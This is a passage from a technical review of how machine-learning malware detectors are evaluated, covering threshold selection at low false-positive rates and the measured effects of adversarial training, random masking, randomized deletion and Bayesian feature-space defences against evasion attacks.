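Choosing the threshold on the test set can therefore make a detector look better or worse. For an FPR of exactly 0.1% on the test files, LightGBM would have needed a higher threshold, and its detection rate would have been below 52.6%. For exactly 0.01%, it would have needed a lower threshold, and its detection rate would have been above 23.0%. If the detection rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the FPR, the two rates would have been about 49% and 30%. The second is about 1.3 times the 23.0% that a user would have got.

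The error is also larger where the ROC curve is steeper. Between the two middle rows of the table, LightGBM's detection rate rises by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the FPR, and the neural network's by only about 4. A misplaced threshold therefore changes the neural network's detection rate much less. Nguyen and colleagues also found the smallest errors for this network, which they attributed partly to the model but mostly to the size of the dataset.

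On EMBER2018, LightGBM overshot its targets by more, with a realised FPR of 1.81% for a target of 1% and 0.155% for a target of 0.1%. At the 0.1% target, it detected 69.5% of the malware. The dataset's own baseline detected about 87% at 0.1%, judging by the comparison that Brown and colleagues cite. A looser threshold cannot lower the detection rate, so this difference must come from the models, probably their training settings. MalConv stayed within the 0.1% target, with a realised FPR of 0.081%, and detected 50.0% of the malware.

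Logistic regression had the highest accuracy of the three models on EMBER2018, at 94.7%, but at a target FPR of 0.1% it flagged no files. Some harmless programs scored so high that any threshold strict enough to meet the target was also above the scores of all the malware.

### A score that subtracts the overrun

Once the realised FPRs differ, detection rates alone no longer show which detector is better. Nguyen and colleagues therefore combined the two rates in one score. With D for the detection rate, F for the realised FPR and T for the target, it is

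C = D − max(F − T, 0) / T.

The second term is the amount by which the detector's realised FPR exceeds the target, as a proportion of the target. It is zero if the detector meets the target. In the paper's example, a detector catches 90% of malware with a realised FPR of 0.11%. If the target was 0.1%, the excess is a tenth of the target and the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the target was 0.01%, the excess is ten times the target and the score is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1.

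For LightGBM on SOREL-20M at a target of 0.1%, the score is 0.526 − 0.493, or about 0.03. The neural network scores 0.944, the same as its detection rate.

Nguyen and colleagues used the score to evaluate a method that adjusts each file's result for two kinds of model uncertainty. If copies of a model give a file different scores, their training data probably contained few similar files. Agreement on a middling score suggests that the file is ambiguous. The researchers added a multiple of each uncertainty measure to the file's score and chose the multiples using the validation data.

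For LightGBM at the 0.1% target, the best version of this adjustment lowered the realised FPR to 0.097%. The detection rate rose only from 52.6% to 53.4%, but the combined score rose from 0.03 to 0.53. The neural network had little room to improve. Its detection rate rose from 94.4% to at most 94.7%, and two of the three versions raised its FPR slightly above the target.

The score penalizes a 10% overrun as much as missing another 10% of all malware. This weighting is arbitrary, and it makes the score very sensitive to chance on a small test set. At a target of 0.01% on EMBER2018, one false alarm over the limit lowers the score as much as 10,000 missed malicious files. The score also does not reward staying well below the target.

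A detector that flags nothing scores zero, which beats any detector whose overrun is larger than its detection rate. This happened with logistic regression on EMBER2018 at a target of 0.01%. The unadjusted version flagged nothing and scored 0, while one adjusted version raised 86 false alarms instead of 10 and scored −7.6. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the higher-scoring version is equivalent to having no antivirus installed, so readers still need to see the detection and false-positive rates alongside the score.

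### Averaging similar models

The five copies of each model behind the SOREL-20M results differ only in the random numbers used in training. Such copies make many of the same mistakes, so researchers usually expect combining different kinds of model to help more. But Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the copies helped a great deal at low FPRs.

They measured the area under the part of the ROC curve with an FPR of up to 0.1%. Dividing this area by its width gives the average detection rate over that range:

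| Dataset and model | Single model | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M, neural network (5 copies) | 89.9% | 92.7% |
| SOREL-20M, LightGBM (5 copies) | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| EMBER2018, LightGBM (16 copies) | 54.3% | 60.5% |
| EMBER2018, MalConv (16 runs) | 32.9% | 40.8% |

A single MalConv network was run 16 times on each file, with a random tenth of the units in some layers switched off each time. None of the four AUCs rose by more than half a percentage point, so reporting only AUC would have hidden most of the benefit. The gain was larger still at the strictest setting, an FPR of 0.001% on SOREL-20M, where a single neural network detected about 69% of the malware on average and the five networks together detected 80%.

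A likely reason is that a few benign files with very high scores determine a strict threshold. One network may give a benign file an extreme score by chance, but all five rarely do so for the same file. Averaging lowers that file's score, so the threshold can be lower too.

Scoring takes five times as much computation, but the software extracts the features only once because the copies share them. Some defences also average or take a vote over many altered copies of a file, so part of any improvement may come from the averaging itself. A fair comparison would give the undefended detector the same number of models or runs.

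### How many benign files a low rate needs

Even a threshold with exactly the right FPR will produce slightly more or fewer false alarms than expected on a particular test set. Suppose the true FPR is F and the test has n benign files, each with the same independent chance F of a false alarm. The number of false alarms then follows a binomial distribution with mean nF and variance nF(1 − F). Dividing the count by n gives the measured FPR, whose standard deviation is

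√(F(1 − F) / n).

What matters is how large this is relative to F. Dividing by F, and treating 1 − F as 1 because F is tiny, gives a relative error of about

1 / √(nF).

The precision therefore depends only on nF, the expected number of false alarms. For the two datasets, with 100,000 and 2,834,441 benign test files, this gives:

| FPR | EMBER2018, expected false alarms | Relative error | SOREL-20M, expected false alarms | Relative error |
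|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 3% | 28,344 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 2,834 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 32% | 283 | 6% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 100% | 28 | 19% |

About 95% of measurements fall within two standard deviations of the true value. On EMBER2018, a detector with a true FPR of 0.1% will usually have a measured FPR between 0.08% and 0.12%. A detector with a true FPR of 0.01% will usually produce between 4 and 17 false alarms, so its highest plausible measurement is about four times its lowest.

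Nguyen and colleagues' rule of thumb of at least 100 expected errors means accepting a relative error of 10%. Halving that error takes four times as many files. Measuring an FPR of 0.001% by this rule would take ten million benign files. Their own EMBER2018 results at an FPR of 0.01% break the rule because they are based on about ten false alarms.

A test with no false alarms also leaves the true FPR uncertain. If the true FPR is 3/n, a test on n benign files has about a 5% chance of producing none. A test with no false alarms on 100,000 benign files is thus still compatible with an FPR of 0.003%.

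The threshold has a sampling error of its own, because it depends on which benign files happen to be in the validation set. If k validation files score above it, its true FPR has a relative error of about 1/√k. Both errors affect the realised FPR, and together they come to about

√(1/k + 1/(nF)).

With 100 false alarms in each set, this is 14%. Aiming for 90% of the target FPR helps only a little at this sample size. On EMBER2018 with a 0.1% target, a threshold with a true FPR of 0.09% would still have a measured FPR above the target about one time in seven.

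On SOREL-20M, LightGBM missed its target even though the margin was more than enough to cover chance. A threshold aimed at 0.09% should have raised about 2,550 false alarms, plus or minus a hundred or so, but it raised 4,232. The benign files may have changed between the validation and test periods. They may also have come in groups, such as versions of the same installer. The formula assumes independent files, but a detector that wrongly flags one version will probably flag the others too. The binomial error is then too small, and a larger dataset helps only if it contains more different programs.

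### What later papers do

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) cites Nguyen and colleagues and follows most of the procedure. In its detector, S1Mal, a language model reads a description of each program and answers questions about the program's behaviour. Decision trees then combine the answers with a score computed from the model's internal representation of the program. The researchers set each threshold for a 1% FPR on 2,785 benign validation files, froze it and reported the realised FPR on 6,126 benign test files.

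Across ten detectors, the realised FPR ranged from 0.95% to 1.91%. Basciano and colleagues attribute this spread to the small validation set, in which 27 false alarms determine the threshold. The formula above gives a relative error of 23% for these numbers, so chance alone would rarely produce 1.91%. The validation and test sets also contained different programs, which probably widened the spread. This makes the test realistic, because a detector in use constantly scans programs that were not in its validation set.

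In the main comparison, S1Mal detected 93.5% of the malware at a realised FPR of 1.45%, and a simpler version detected 90.9% at 1.11%. At S1Mal's FPR, the simpler version would have detected 92.2%, so about half of S1Mal's apparent gain came from a more lenient threshold.

Their results also show that changing a model can easily make its old threshold unsuitable. To run the language model on a laptop, they stored its weights with only five bits each. On 1,013 test files, the AUC of a version without the behavioural questions fell only from 0.992 to 0.983. At the old threshold, however, its FPR dropped from 1.94% to 0.22% and its detection rate from 90.3% to 52.2%. Retraining the model as a defence could shift its scores just as much.

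For an FPR of 0.1%, Basciano and colleagues went back to choosing the threshold from the test curve. S1Mal's detection rate at that threshold is 59.2%, but this figure depends on six benign files, so the FPR has a relative error of about 40%. They write that setting a threshold this strict on validation data would require tens of thousands of benign files.

Other papers adopt only parts of the procedure. *RS-Del* sets its threshold for a 0.5% FPR on the test set in one group of experiments and on the validation set in another. *SLIFER* (2024), a study of detectors that work in sequence, sets all its thresholds on validation data, but the FPR there is 6.7%. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) sets every detector's threshold on the same held-out benign files. It reports only attack success, clean detection rate and computing cost, so readers cannot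 check whether each defence kept to its target FPR.

*ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) is about detecting attackers who query a company's directory to learn about its users and computers. The researchers chose thresholds on the test set in one stage of the work and on the validation set in another, where they allowed less than one false alarm per customer per day. Their example detection rate of 57% also comes from the validation set. The rate may be lower on new data, because they chose the threshold to maximise detection on those same validation files.

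*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) ranks 30 malware detectors but sets a threshold for a 1% FPR on only six of them. It keeps that threshold when testing on files from later years, as a user would. But it ranks detectors by F1 score, which depends on the share of malware in each test. The other 24 detectors, which offer provable robustness, keep their original voting rule and have no target FPR, so their FPR may differ from that of the six.

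Joyce and colleagues took EMBER2024's detection rate of 94.48% from the test curve, although Raff and Holt co-wrote both that paper and the one by Nguyen and colleagues. With about 3,030 false alarms at an FPR of 1%, the sampling error is under 2%, but the detection rate doesn't show what FPR a threshold chosen in advance would have produced. EMBER2024 has no separate validation set, but its users can easily make one from the last four weeks of the training period, which contain 101,000 benign files, enough for about 100 false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%.

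The same problem arises when researchers count alarms per day. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how many simulated attacks on a large company each system could find with at most ten false alarms a day. That measure uses the true labels to choose the best threshold for each simulation, so Canale also fixed the thresholds on three simulations and tested them on seven others. Systems that combined weak signals still beat hand-tuned rules, so the main comparison here did not depend on choosing the threshold afterwards.

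In *Toward Robust Malware Detection*, Huynh, Huynh and Trinh (2026) propose a five-part Robust Malware Evaluation Protocol. Under this protocol, researchers would split their data by time, examine the ROC curve at FPRs of 0.1% or lower, report PR AUC, test evasive malware separately, and complete a checklist of practical requirements such as speed and the acceptable number of false alarms. Huynh and colleagues also ask for large benign collections. An evaluation that followed these rules would improve on many of the papers that report only accuracy or AUC.

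The protocol does not specify which data to use for setting the threshold, does not require researchers to report the realised FPR, and does not cite Nguyen and colleagues. A researcher could therefore follow it completely and still read the detection rate at 0.1% FPR off the test curve. Huynh and colleagues present EMBER2024 as satisfying all five parts of the protocol.

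## Adversarial training of detectors that read raw bytes

Adversarial training can make a detector flag more harmless programs. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) observed this in a neural network that read a list of 22,761 zeros and ones, each recording whether a Windows program calls a particular system function. Their feature-space attacks could add function calls to a malicious program's list but not remove any, because removal might break the program. They trained one network on unaltered files and five others on malware that different search methods had altered.

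The ordinary network had an FPR of 8.2%. Four of the search methods look for the additions that increase the network's error most, and the networks trained with them had FPRs of 8.2%, 9.1%, 9.6% and 11.8%. The network with the highest FPR was also the most robust. One attack got 35% of the malware past it and the others got at most 7%, while several attacks got 99.7% past the ordinary network.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the altered malware in the training data, whose lists look more like those of benign programs. A network that learns to flag such lists will also flag some benign programs with similar ones. It catches more unaltered malware for the same reason, and the most robust network detected 94.3% of it, up from 91.9%. The fifth search method, from earlier work by another team, instead lowered the FPR to 4.3% and detection of unaltered malware to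 86.0%, perhaps because the altered files it produces aren't always the ones the network is least likely to call malicious.

The test set had 3,800 benign files, so the rise to 11.8% means 137 more false alarms, too many to put down to chance. The rise to 9.1% means only 34 more, which could be chance. More importantly, the FPR and the clean detection rate rose together, as they would with a lower threshold. Only comparing the networks at the same FPR would show how much of the extra robustness came from a more lenient operating point.

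### Altering real programs

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. They set each model's threshold separately to give an FPR of 0.1%, and they altered real programs instead of lists of features. Their detector was MalConv, the network that reads a file's raw bytes, with input limited to the first 2 MB.

The data came from VTFeed, a collection of 278,316 Windows programs, all 32-bit and no larger than 5 MB. An earlier team collected them over two weeks in 2020 from files that people uploaded to VirusTotal. As in EMBER 2017, a file counts as malicious if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did. The test set has 13,926 benign and 13,906 malicious files.

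VTFeed is an easy test for MalConv. The undefended model detects 96.1% of the malware at an FPR of 0.1%, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured 50.0% for a MalConv model on EMBER2018. The VTFeed test files are a random sample rather than the newest ones, so there is no concept drift between training and testing. About a quarter of the malware is also labeled VirLock, and files from that family will be in both the training and the test set.

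Lucas and colleagues used three kinds of attack, all of which leave the program's behaviour unchanged:

- Rewriting replaces instructions with equivalent ones and doesn't change the file's size.
- Displacement moves pieces of code to another part of the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
- Appending adds bytes that never run to the end of the file.

The attacker knows the model completely and keeps the changes that lower the score. Displacement and appending could enlarge a file by at most 1%, 3% or 5%, and the success rates below are averages over these three limits unless stated otherwise.

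The researchers tested every model on the same 100 malicious files from the test set. Each file was smaller than 512 KB, and the undefended model had flagged all of them at its 0.1% threshold. None was packed, meaning that no tool had compressed or encrypted its code. Each attack had up to 200 rounds to get a file's score below the attacked model's threshold, and they repeated each attack five times to reduce noise.

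Running the attacks at this strength during training would have been far too slow. One pass through the training data takes 55,000 batches of eight files, with four files altered in each batch. Altering all of those files at the speed of the original rewriting attack would take about 31 years. The researchers therefore limited rewriting and displacement to between one and ten rounds per training file, made the code faster and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. A pass then took one to ten days. They started from the undefended model each time, so any change in results came from the additional training.

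### Attack success and clean detection

After a full pass, the results were as follows.

| Attack used in training | Success of displacement | Success of rewriting | Success of appending | Clean detection at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Displacement (average of 4 models) | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Rewriting (average of 4 models) | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95.4% |
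| Appending, up to 1% | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

The four displacement models differ in how many rounds the attack had for each training file. Training with ten rounds cut the displacement attack's success rate from 90% to 9% and lowered clean detection by 1.5 percentage points, to 94.6%.

Adversarial training works only if the attack's changes to the training files are well chosen. When Lucas and colleagues trained a model on files with random displacements, clean detection was still about 95%, but displacement attacks succeeded 78% of the time. Random changes had about the same drawbacks as well-chosen ones and gave much less protection.

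Of the three attacks, training against appending reduced detection of unaltered malicious files the most, even though the added bytes never run. Training on all three attacks together reduced it less than training on appending alone and protected better against appending. The model trained on all three still missed about 680 more of the 13,906 unaltered malicious files than the undefended model did.

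An average over the three size limits hides the attacker's best option. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the results for each limit separately. Against the model trained on all three attacks, appending succeeded on 9% of files when it could add 1% to their size, on 21% when it could add 3%, and on 33% when it could add 5%. An attacker who doesn't mind a slightly larger file would add the 5%.

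### Detection under attack

The detection rate under attack is the clean detection rate multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. Under the displacement attack, it is 0.961 × 0.10 = 9.6% for the undefended model and 0.912 × 0.86 = 78.4% for the model trained on all three attacks.

| Attack on all malware | Undefended | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Rewriting | 71.1% | 79.3% |
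| Displacement | 9.6% | 78.4% |
| Appending, average | 15.4% | 72.0% |
| Appending, up to 5% | 4.8% | 61.1% |

These figures assume that the 100 attacked files are typical of all malware, which is doubtful. Only 8,576 of the 13,906 malicious test files met the technical requirements for an attack, mainly because the others were packed or the software could not disassemble them. The calculation also assumes that any malware a model missed before the attack would still be missed after it.

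A third assumption probably makes the defended model look worse than it is. The researchers chose the 100 files because the undefended model flagged them, so the defended model may have missed a few even before the attack. The formula would then count those misses twice. If the formula didn't multiply by the clean detection rate, the defended model's detection rates would be 87% for rewriting, 86% for displacement and 79% for appending on average.

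The defence is worth having only if attackers alter enough of their malware in these ways. If they alter none, the defended model catches 4.9 percentage points less malware than the undefended one. It catches more once they alter more than about 7% of their files by displacement, 8% by appending, or 37% by rewriting. Rewriting was a fairly weak attack to begin with, and someone who expects attackers to use only that might reasonably keep the undefended model.

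Lucas and colleagues also tested alterations not used in training, such as renaming a program's sections or adding new ones. The model trained on all three attacks still flagged 49% of the 100 files, compared with 23% for the undefended model. Some of the protection therefore carries over to other attacks, but an attacker with a new method would still get about half of these files through. The comparison is rough because some of these alterations occasionally break the program.

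### How training on larger changes backfired

One defended model performed much worse than an undefended model. Training on files with up to 1% appended bytes had reduced the success of appending attacks, as had training on a mixture of 1% and 3%. When the researchers added files with 5% appended bytes, clean detection at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 96% to 17%. Attack success rose from 84% to 94% for appending, from 90% to 94% for displacement, and from 26% to 94% for rewriting.

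Lucas and colleagues explain that the loss of accuracy made it easier for attackers to get under the threshold. Only 14 of the 13,926 benign test files may score above it, so if adversarial training raises the scores of a few dozen harmless programs, the threshold has to rise too. Attackers then don't have to lower a malicious file's score as much to evade detection.

Many of the successes probably required no attack. At this threshold, the model misses 83% of unaltered malware. If it missed the same share of the 100 test files, 83 of them would have scored below the threshold from the start and counted as evasions whatever the attacker did. That would also explain why three very different attacks had the same success rate.

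This may well be the effect that Al-Dujaili and colleagues described, measured differently. They kept the threshold fixed, so higher scores for benign files led to more false alarms. Here the threshold was adjusted to keep the number of false alarms constant, so the same kind of change led to more missed malware.

A faster training method called Greedy failed in a similar way. It overwrites the bytes that most influence the model, wherever they are in the file and whether or not the program still runs. When it overwrote 1% of each file, clean detection fell to 86%, while the success rate of displacement fell to 67% and that of appending to 54%. At 3% and 5%, the reported clean accuracy was much lower than before the training, and attacks succeeded more often.

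*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes adversarial training of Magika, Google's model for recognising a file's type from its bytes. The training made Magika more robust to changes of about five bytes, but attacks that changed more bytes still worked, and stronger training lowered its accuracy on ordinary files. The study measured accuracy across file types, so it doesn't show how adversarial training would affect detection at a fixed FPR.

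### Detection recovers with longer training

The harm to clean detection is greatest early in training. Lucas and colleagues measured it at three points during the pass through the data, again at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack used in training | After 10,000 batches | After 25,000 | After 55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement (average of 4 models) | 89.8% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Rewriting (average of 4 models) | 92.4% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
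| Appending, up to 1% | 84.4% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| All three | 83.8% | 89.1% | 91.2% |

Displacement training produced most of its robustness in the first 10,000 batches, which reduced the success rate of displacement attacks from 90% to 21%. The remaining 45,000 batches reduced it only to 14%. Judging by attack success alone, someone might have stopped early to save several days of computing, but the detector would then have missed 10.2% of ordinary malware instead of 5.2%.

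The detection rate under attack reflects both changes. With displacement training, it rises from about 71% after 10,000 batches to 82% at the end, and roughly two fifths of that improvement comes from better clean detection.

No model got back to 96.1%. The researchers stopped after one pass because of the cost and the shrinking improvements. The appending model's clean detection still rose about three points between the last two measurements, so a second pass might have helped it.

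### How firm these numbers are

Lucas and colleagues set every threshold on the test set, so each depends on about 14 benign files, far fewer than the 100 false alarms that Nguyen and colleagues recommend. By chance alone, a threshold that gives an FPR of 0.1% on the test set could have a true FPR anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.16%. VTFeed's validation set, with 13,961 benign files, is just as small, but setting the thresholds on it would have shown how far the realised FPR strays from the target.

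The FPR on later files can be far from its target. Canale tested a detector on the BODMAS collection of Windows files, with a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% on the training data. The realised FPR in later months was between 0.05% and 0.62%. The VTFeed experiments could not measure such changes because all the files come from the same two weeks.

If MalConv's ROC curve on VTFeed is about as flat as the neural network's on SOREL-20M, a typical chance error in the threshold would change its detection rate by about half a percentage point. In that case, the differences between 94.6%, 94.8% and 95.4% are too small to interpret. The drop from 96.1% to 91.2% is probably real, and the drop to 17% certainly is.

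The attack success rates are less precise because they come from only 100 files. For a rate of 14%, two standard deviations are about seven percentage points. Repeating each attack five times reduces the randomness of the attack but doesn't add files. The difference between 9% for displacement training with ten rounds and 14% for training on all three attacks could therefore be chance, but the reduction from 90% is too large to be.

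Averaging over five repeats also favours the defender a little, because a real attacker can run the attack five times and use whichever file evades the detector.

These results are for an FPR of 0.1%, and a looser or stricter threshold would change which files evade detection. For that reason, Li and colleagues later ran a newer attack at three different FPRs and combined the successful files into one training set.

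### The best of 375 models

In 2024, Lucas and colleagues improved the Greedy method to create GreedyBlock, which overwrites one to five continuous blocks of bytes. These changes look more like the real attacks than scattered changes do. GreedyBlock alters only one of the eight files in each batch, so most of the training still uses unaltered programs. Training also ignores a random share of the input and of the network's internal values, to reduce the network's reliance on a few bytes.

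The most robust GreedyBlock model had a clean detection rate of 96% at an FPR of 0.1%, the same as the undefended model to the nearest percentage point. The most successful of the seven attack variants evaded it on 17% of files, compared with 33% for the earlier model trained on all three attacks. Its detection rate under the worst attack would therefore be about 80%, compared with 61% for the earlier model. Training took about 11 days of computing time instead of 173.

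If these numbers are accurate, a detector can be robust at a strict threshold without losing any clean detection. But the researchers trained 375 models with different settings, attacked them all with the same 100 files and picked the most robust. Some models will have done well on those files by luck, and picking the best one favours them. The researchers also set the thresholds on the test set again. The improvement over 33% is large enough that luck is unlikely to explain all of it, but attacks using new malicious files would probably succeed somewhat more than 17% of the time. The 11 days also exclude the search for the most robust model, in which the attacks took several months.

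The other models show how easily this kind of training goes wrong. Only 246 of the 375 detected at least 80% of unaltered malware at an FPR of 0.1%, although some of the 129 that fell short had deliberately extreme settings, such as ignoring 75% of the input.

### Hiding bytes at random

Another defense is to hide part of each file from the detector, which may also hide some of the attacker's changes. Lucas and colleagues tested random masking, in which they masked a random 25% of a program's executable bytes before MalConv read it. The displacement attack's success rate fell from 86% to 65% (the undefended rate was 90% in their main experiment), but detection of unmodified malware at an FPR of 0.1% also fell, from 96% to 56%.

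By the formula used above, masking raises detection under attack only from about 13% to 20%. The second figure could be as high as 35% if the 65% includes files that the masked model had missed before the attack. At 35%, masking would increase overall detection only if malware authors used displacement on at least about two thirds of their files. At 20%, they would have to use it on almost 90%. Displacement training gave far more protection on the same data and lowered clean detection by one or two percentage points, compared with 40 for masking.

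*RS-Del*, co-written by Lucas and Bauer from the adversarial training work, goes further and deletes most of the file. It removes each byte with probability p, runs MalConv on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions. The basic version flags the file if MalConv classifies more than half of the shortened copies as malicious. MalConv is also trained on shortened files, so these copies resemble its training data.

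Unlike adversarial training, this comes with a guarantee. Suppose an attacker changes r bytes. With probability pʳ, a random copy leaves out all r of them, and it is then identical to the copy that the same deletions would produce from the original file. The attack can therefore change the verdict on at most a share 1 − pʳ of the copies. If a share m of the copies looked malicious before the attack, at least

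m − (1 − pʳ)

still do afterwards. The file stays flagged as long as this is above one half. With p = 97% and every copy looking malicious, the guarantee covers changes to 22 bytes, because 0.97²² is 0.51 and 0.97²³ is just under 0.50. The paper proves that the same bound holds when the attacker inserts or deletes bytes. In practice the detector has to estimate m from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

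On VTFeed, the paper reports the loss of accuracy with every model set to an FPR of 0.5% on the test set. Because this set has almost equal numbers of benign and malicious files, readers can estimate the detection rates.

| Share of bytes deleted | Changes covered, median file | Accuracy | Approximate clean detection at 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | none | 98.9% | 98% |
| 97% | 22 bytes | 92.1% | 85% |
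| 99% | 68 bytes | 86.9% | 74% |

A 7-point drop in accuracy understates the loss in detection, which is about 14 points. The FPR is the same for each model, so nearly all the additional errors are missed malware, and malware is only half of the test set. At an FPR of 0.1%, the detection rates would be lower still.

Detection fell less on the paper's other dataset, Sleipnir2, which combines the malware from Al-Dujaili and colleagues' study with new benign files from a Windows 7 installation. The detector deleted 99.5% of the bytes and still detected about 93% of the malware at an FPR of 0.5%, compared with 98% for the undefended model. Its robustness guarantee covered changes to 137 bytes in the median file.

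The researchers could extend this coverage without losing detection by requiring fewer votes to flag a file. One version flagged a file if at least 5% of its copies looked malicious, and used a stricter threshold for each copy to keep the overall FPR at 0.5%. The median coverage for malicious files rose to 578 bytes. This made false alarms easier to cause deliberately, but malware authors have little reason to do that.

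Even 578 bytes is small compared with the number of bytes many real attacks change. In the paper's tests, displacement typically changed about 17,000 bytes, and an attack that adds content from benign programs changed about two million. The guarantee doesn't cover such attacks, so the researchers ran them. The detection rates below are for VTFeed with 97% of bytes deleted and an FPR of 0.5%, calculated from the approximate clean detection rates above.

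| Attack on all malware | Undefended | With random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 85% |
| Displacement | 6% | 22% |
| Overwriting unused parts of the file | 4% | 48% |
| Adding content from benign programs | 23% | 0% |

Random deletion helps against displacement, but much less than adversarial training did at a stricter FPR. The comparison is slightly unfair to *RS-Del*, which counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked. Adding benign content evaded the defended model every time. The researchers suspect that the added content overwhelms the signs of malice. When most of a file comes from harmless programs, so does most of what survives the deletion, and the vote across the copies comes out "benign".

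The last two rows would look quite different on Sleipnir2, where random deletion raised the success rate of overwriting from 58% to 85% and lowered that of adding benign content from 99% to 54%. Both effects are the reverse of those on VTFeed. Testing on either dataset alone would have given a misleading idea of which attacks this defence stops.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), a more recent paper on a related defence, compares an ordinary MalConv model with a "smoothed" one without setting them to a common FPR. It finds that both are more than 98% accurate on unaltered files, but the precision and detection rates in the same table imply FPRs of about 1.9% for the ordinary model and 0.5% for the smoothed one.

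Randomly corrupting 20% of the bytes lowered the ordinary model's accuracy to 91.9%, while the smoothed model's stayed at 98.6%. The ordinary model lost accuracy because its FPR rose to about 16%. Its detection rate improved slightly, from 99.3% to 99.8%. In this test, the smoothed model's advantage was fewer false alarms on corrupted harmless files, which is useful but has little to do with evasion.

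## Two defences that work on extracted features

Adversarial training took Lucas and colleagues days of computing per model because they had to alter real programs. If a detector uses extracted features, the defender can save time by altering the feature values instead. Doan, Yang and colleagues did this on EMBER and the much larger SOREL-20M in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (2023). They argue that a detector that withstands altered feature values will also withstand altered programs.

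### From altered numbers to altered programs

Suppose an attacker alters a malicious program so that it still works but its score drops below the threshold. Applying the resulting change in features directly to the original feature list would lower the score just as far. Every successful alteration of a program therefore corresponds to a successful feature-space attack, although the reverse is not true because many feature lists match no working program. It follows that if no permitted change to a file's features gets it past the detector, no real alteration will either.

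This holds only if the permitted changes include everything that a real alteration can do to the features, as the proof assumes. In training, however, each feature could move by at most 0.03, according to a doctoral thesis by Doan (2022). A feature might, for example, record the share of a file's bytes that have a particular value. In a 500,000-byte program where all 256 values are equally common, adding 100,000 copies of one byte raises that value's share from 0.4% to 17%. Before any rescaling, the feature has moved by about 0.17, more than five times the limit.

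The proof also uses a detection threshold of 0.5. The same reasoning works for any other threshold, but a detector that is robust at 0.5 may not be robust at a stricter one, such as the 0.871 that Anderson and Roth's baseline needed for an FPR of 0.1%.

### Training several networks together

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, where an ordinary network has one value for each. The distribution describes all the networks that fit the training data reasonably well. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of this size, so Doan and colleagues approximated it with five complete networks for SOREL-20M and 20 for EMBER. The detector's score is the average of those networks' scores.

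For each training file, a feature-space attack takes 20 steps of up to 0.02 per feature in the direction that most increases the networks' average error. After each step, it pulls any feature that has moved more than 0.03 back to that limit. The networks then learn from the altered file, and an extra term in the update pushes apart networks whose weights have become too similar. This is meant to ensure that an alteration that exploits one network's weakness will often fail against the others.

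The training also alters harmless files to look more malicious, and the networks learn to keep classifying them as benign. This may limit the false alarms that Al-Dujaili and colleagues saw when they altered only malware.

Doan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the difference between the error rates on altered and unaltered files. This limit can be very loose. For example, if the networks give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 both before and after an attack, the attack has had no effect, but the limit is still 28 percentage points. Because the limit averages missed malware and false alarms together, it gives no guarantee at a fixed FPR.

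### Detection rates with and without an attack

The thesis gives clean detection rates at an FPR of 1% for networks without adversarial training. On SOREL-20M, the single network detects 97.74% of the malware and the Bayesian one 97.95%. On EMBER 2018, the rates are 84.32% and 86.43%. Doan and colleagues report that the Bayesian networks have a larger advantage at lower FPRs, of up to 20%, but they show it only in a plot.

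Some of this advantage probably comes from averaging alone, since Nguyen and colleagues' average of five ordinary networks detected a similar 97.8% on SOREL-20M. Doan and colleagues mainly compare against a single network, which does not separate the effect of the Bayesian method from that of averaging.

For the adversarially trained networks, they altered the malicious test files with the same kind of attack and increased the limit on how far each feature could move. The detection rates were these:

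| Largest change per feature | SOREL-20M, single network | SOREL-20M, Bayesian | EMBER 2018, single network | EMBER 2018, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 95.4% | 95.5% | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| 0.03 (as in training) | 93.3% | 94.2% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| 0.05 | 89.9% | 90.5% | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| 0.1 | 47.7% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 78.0% |
| 0.2 | 17.3% | 25.4% | 51.3% | 63.1% |
| 0.3 | 13.3% | 23.1% | 42.8% | 52.6% |

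The paper's headline gain of up to 15% comes from changes of 0.1 on SOREL-20M, more than three times the limit used in training. At the training limit, the Bayesian method gains 0.9 percentage points on SOREL-20M and 4.3 on EMBER, and 2.3 of those 4.3 points existed before the attack. Using ten networks instead of five raised detection on SOREL-20M at 0.1 from 62.9% to 70.0%. Detection still falls steeply beyond 0.05, which matters because the argument about real programs depends on the detector withstanding whatever change a real alteration causes.

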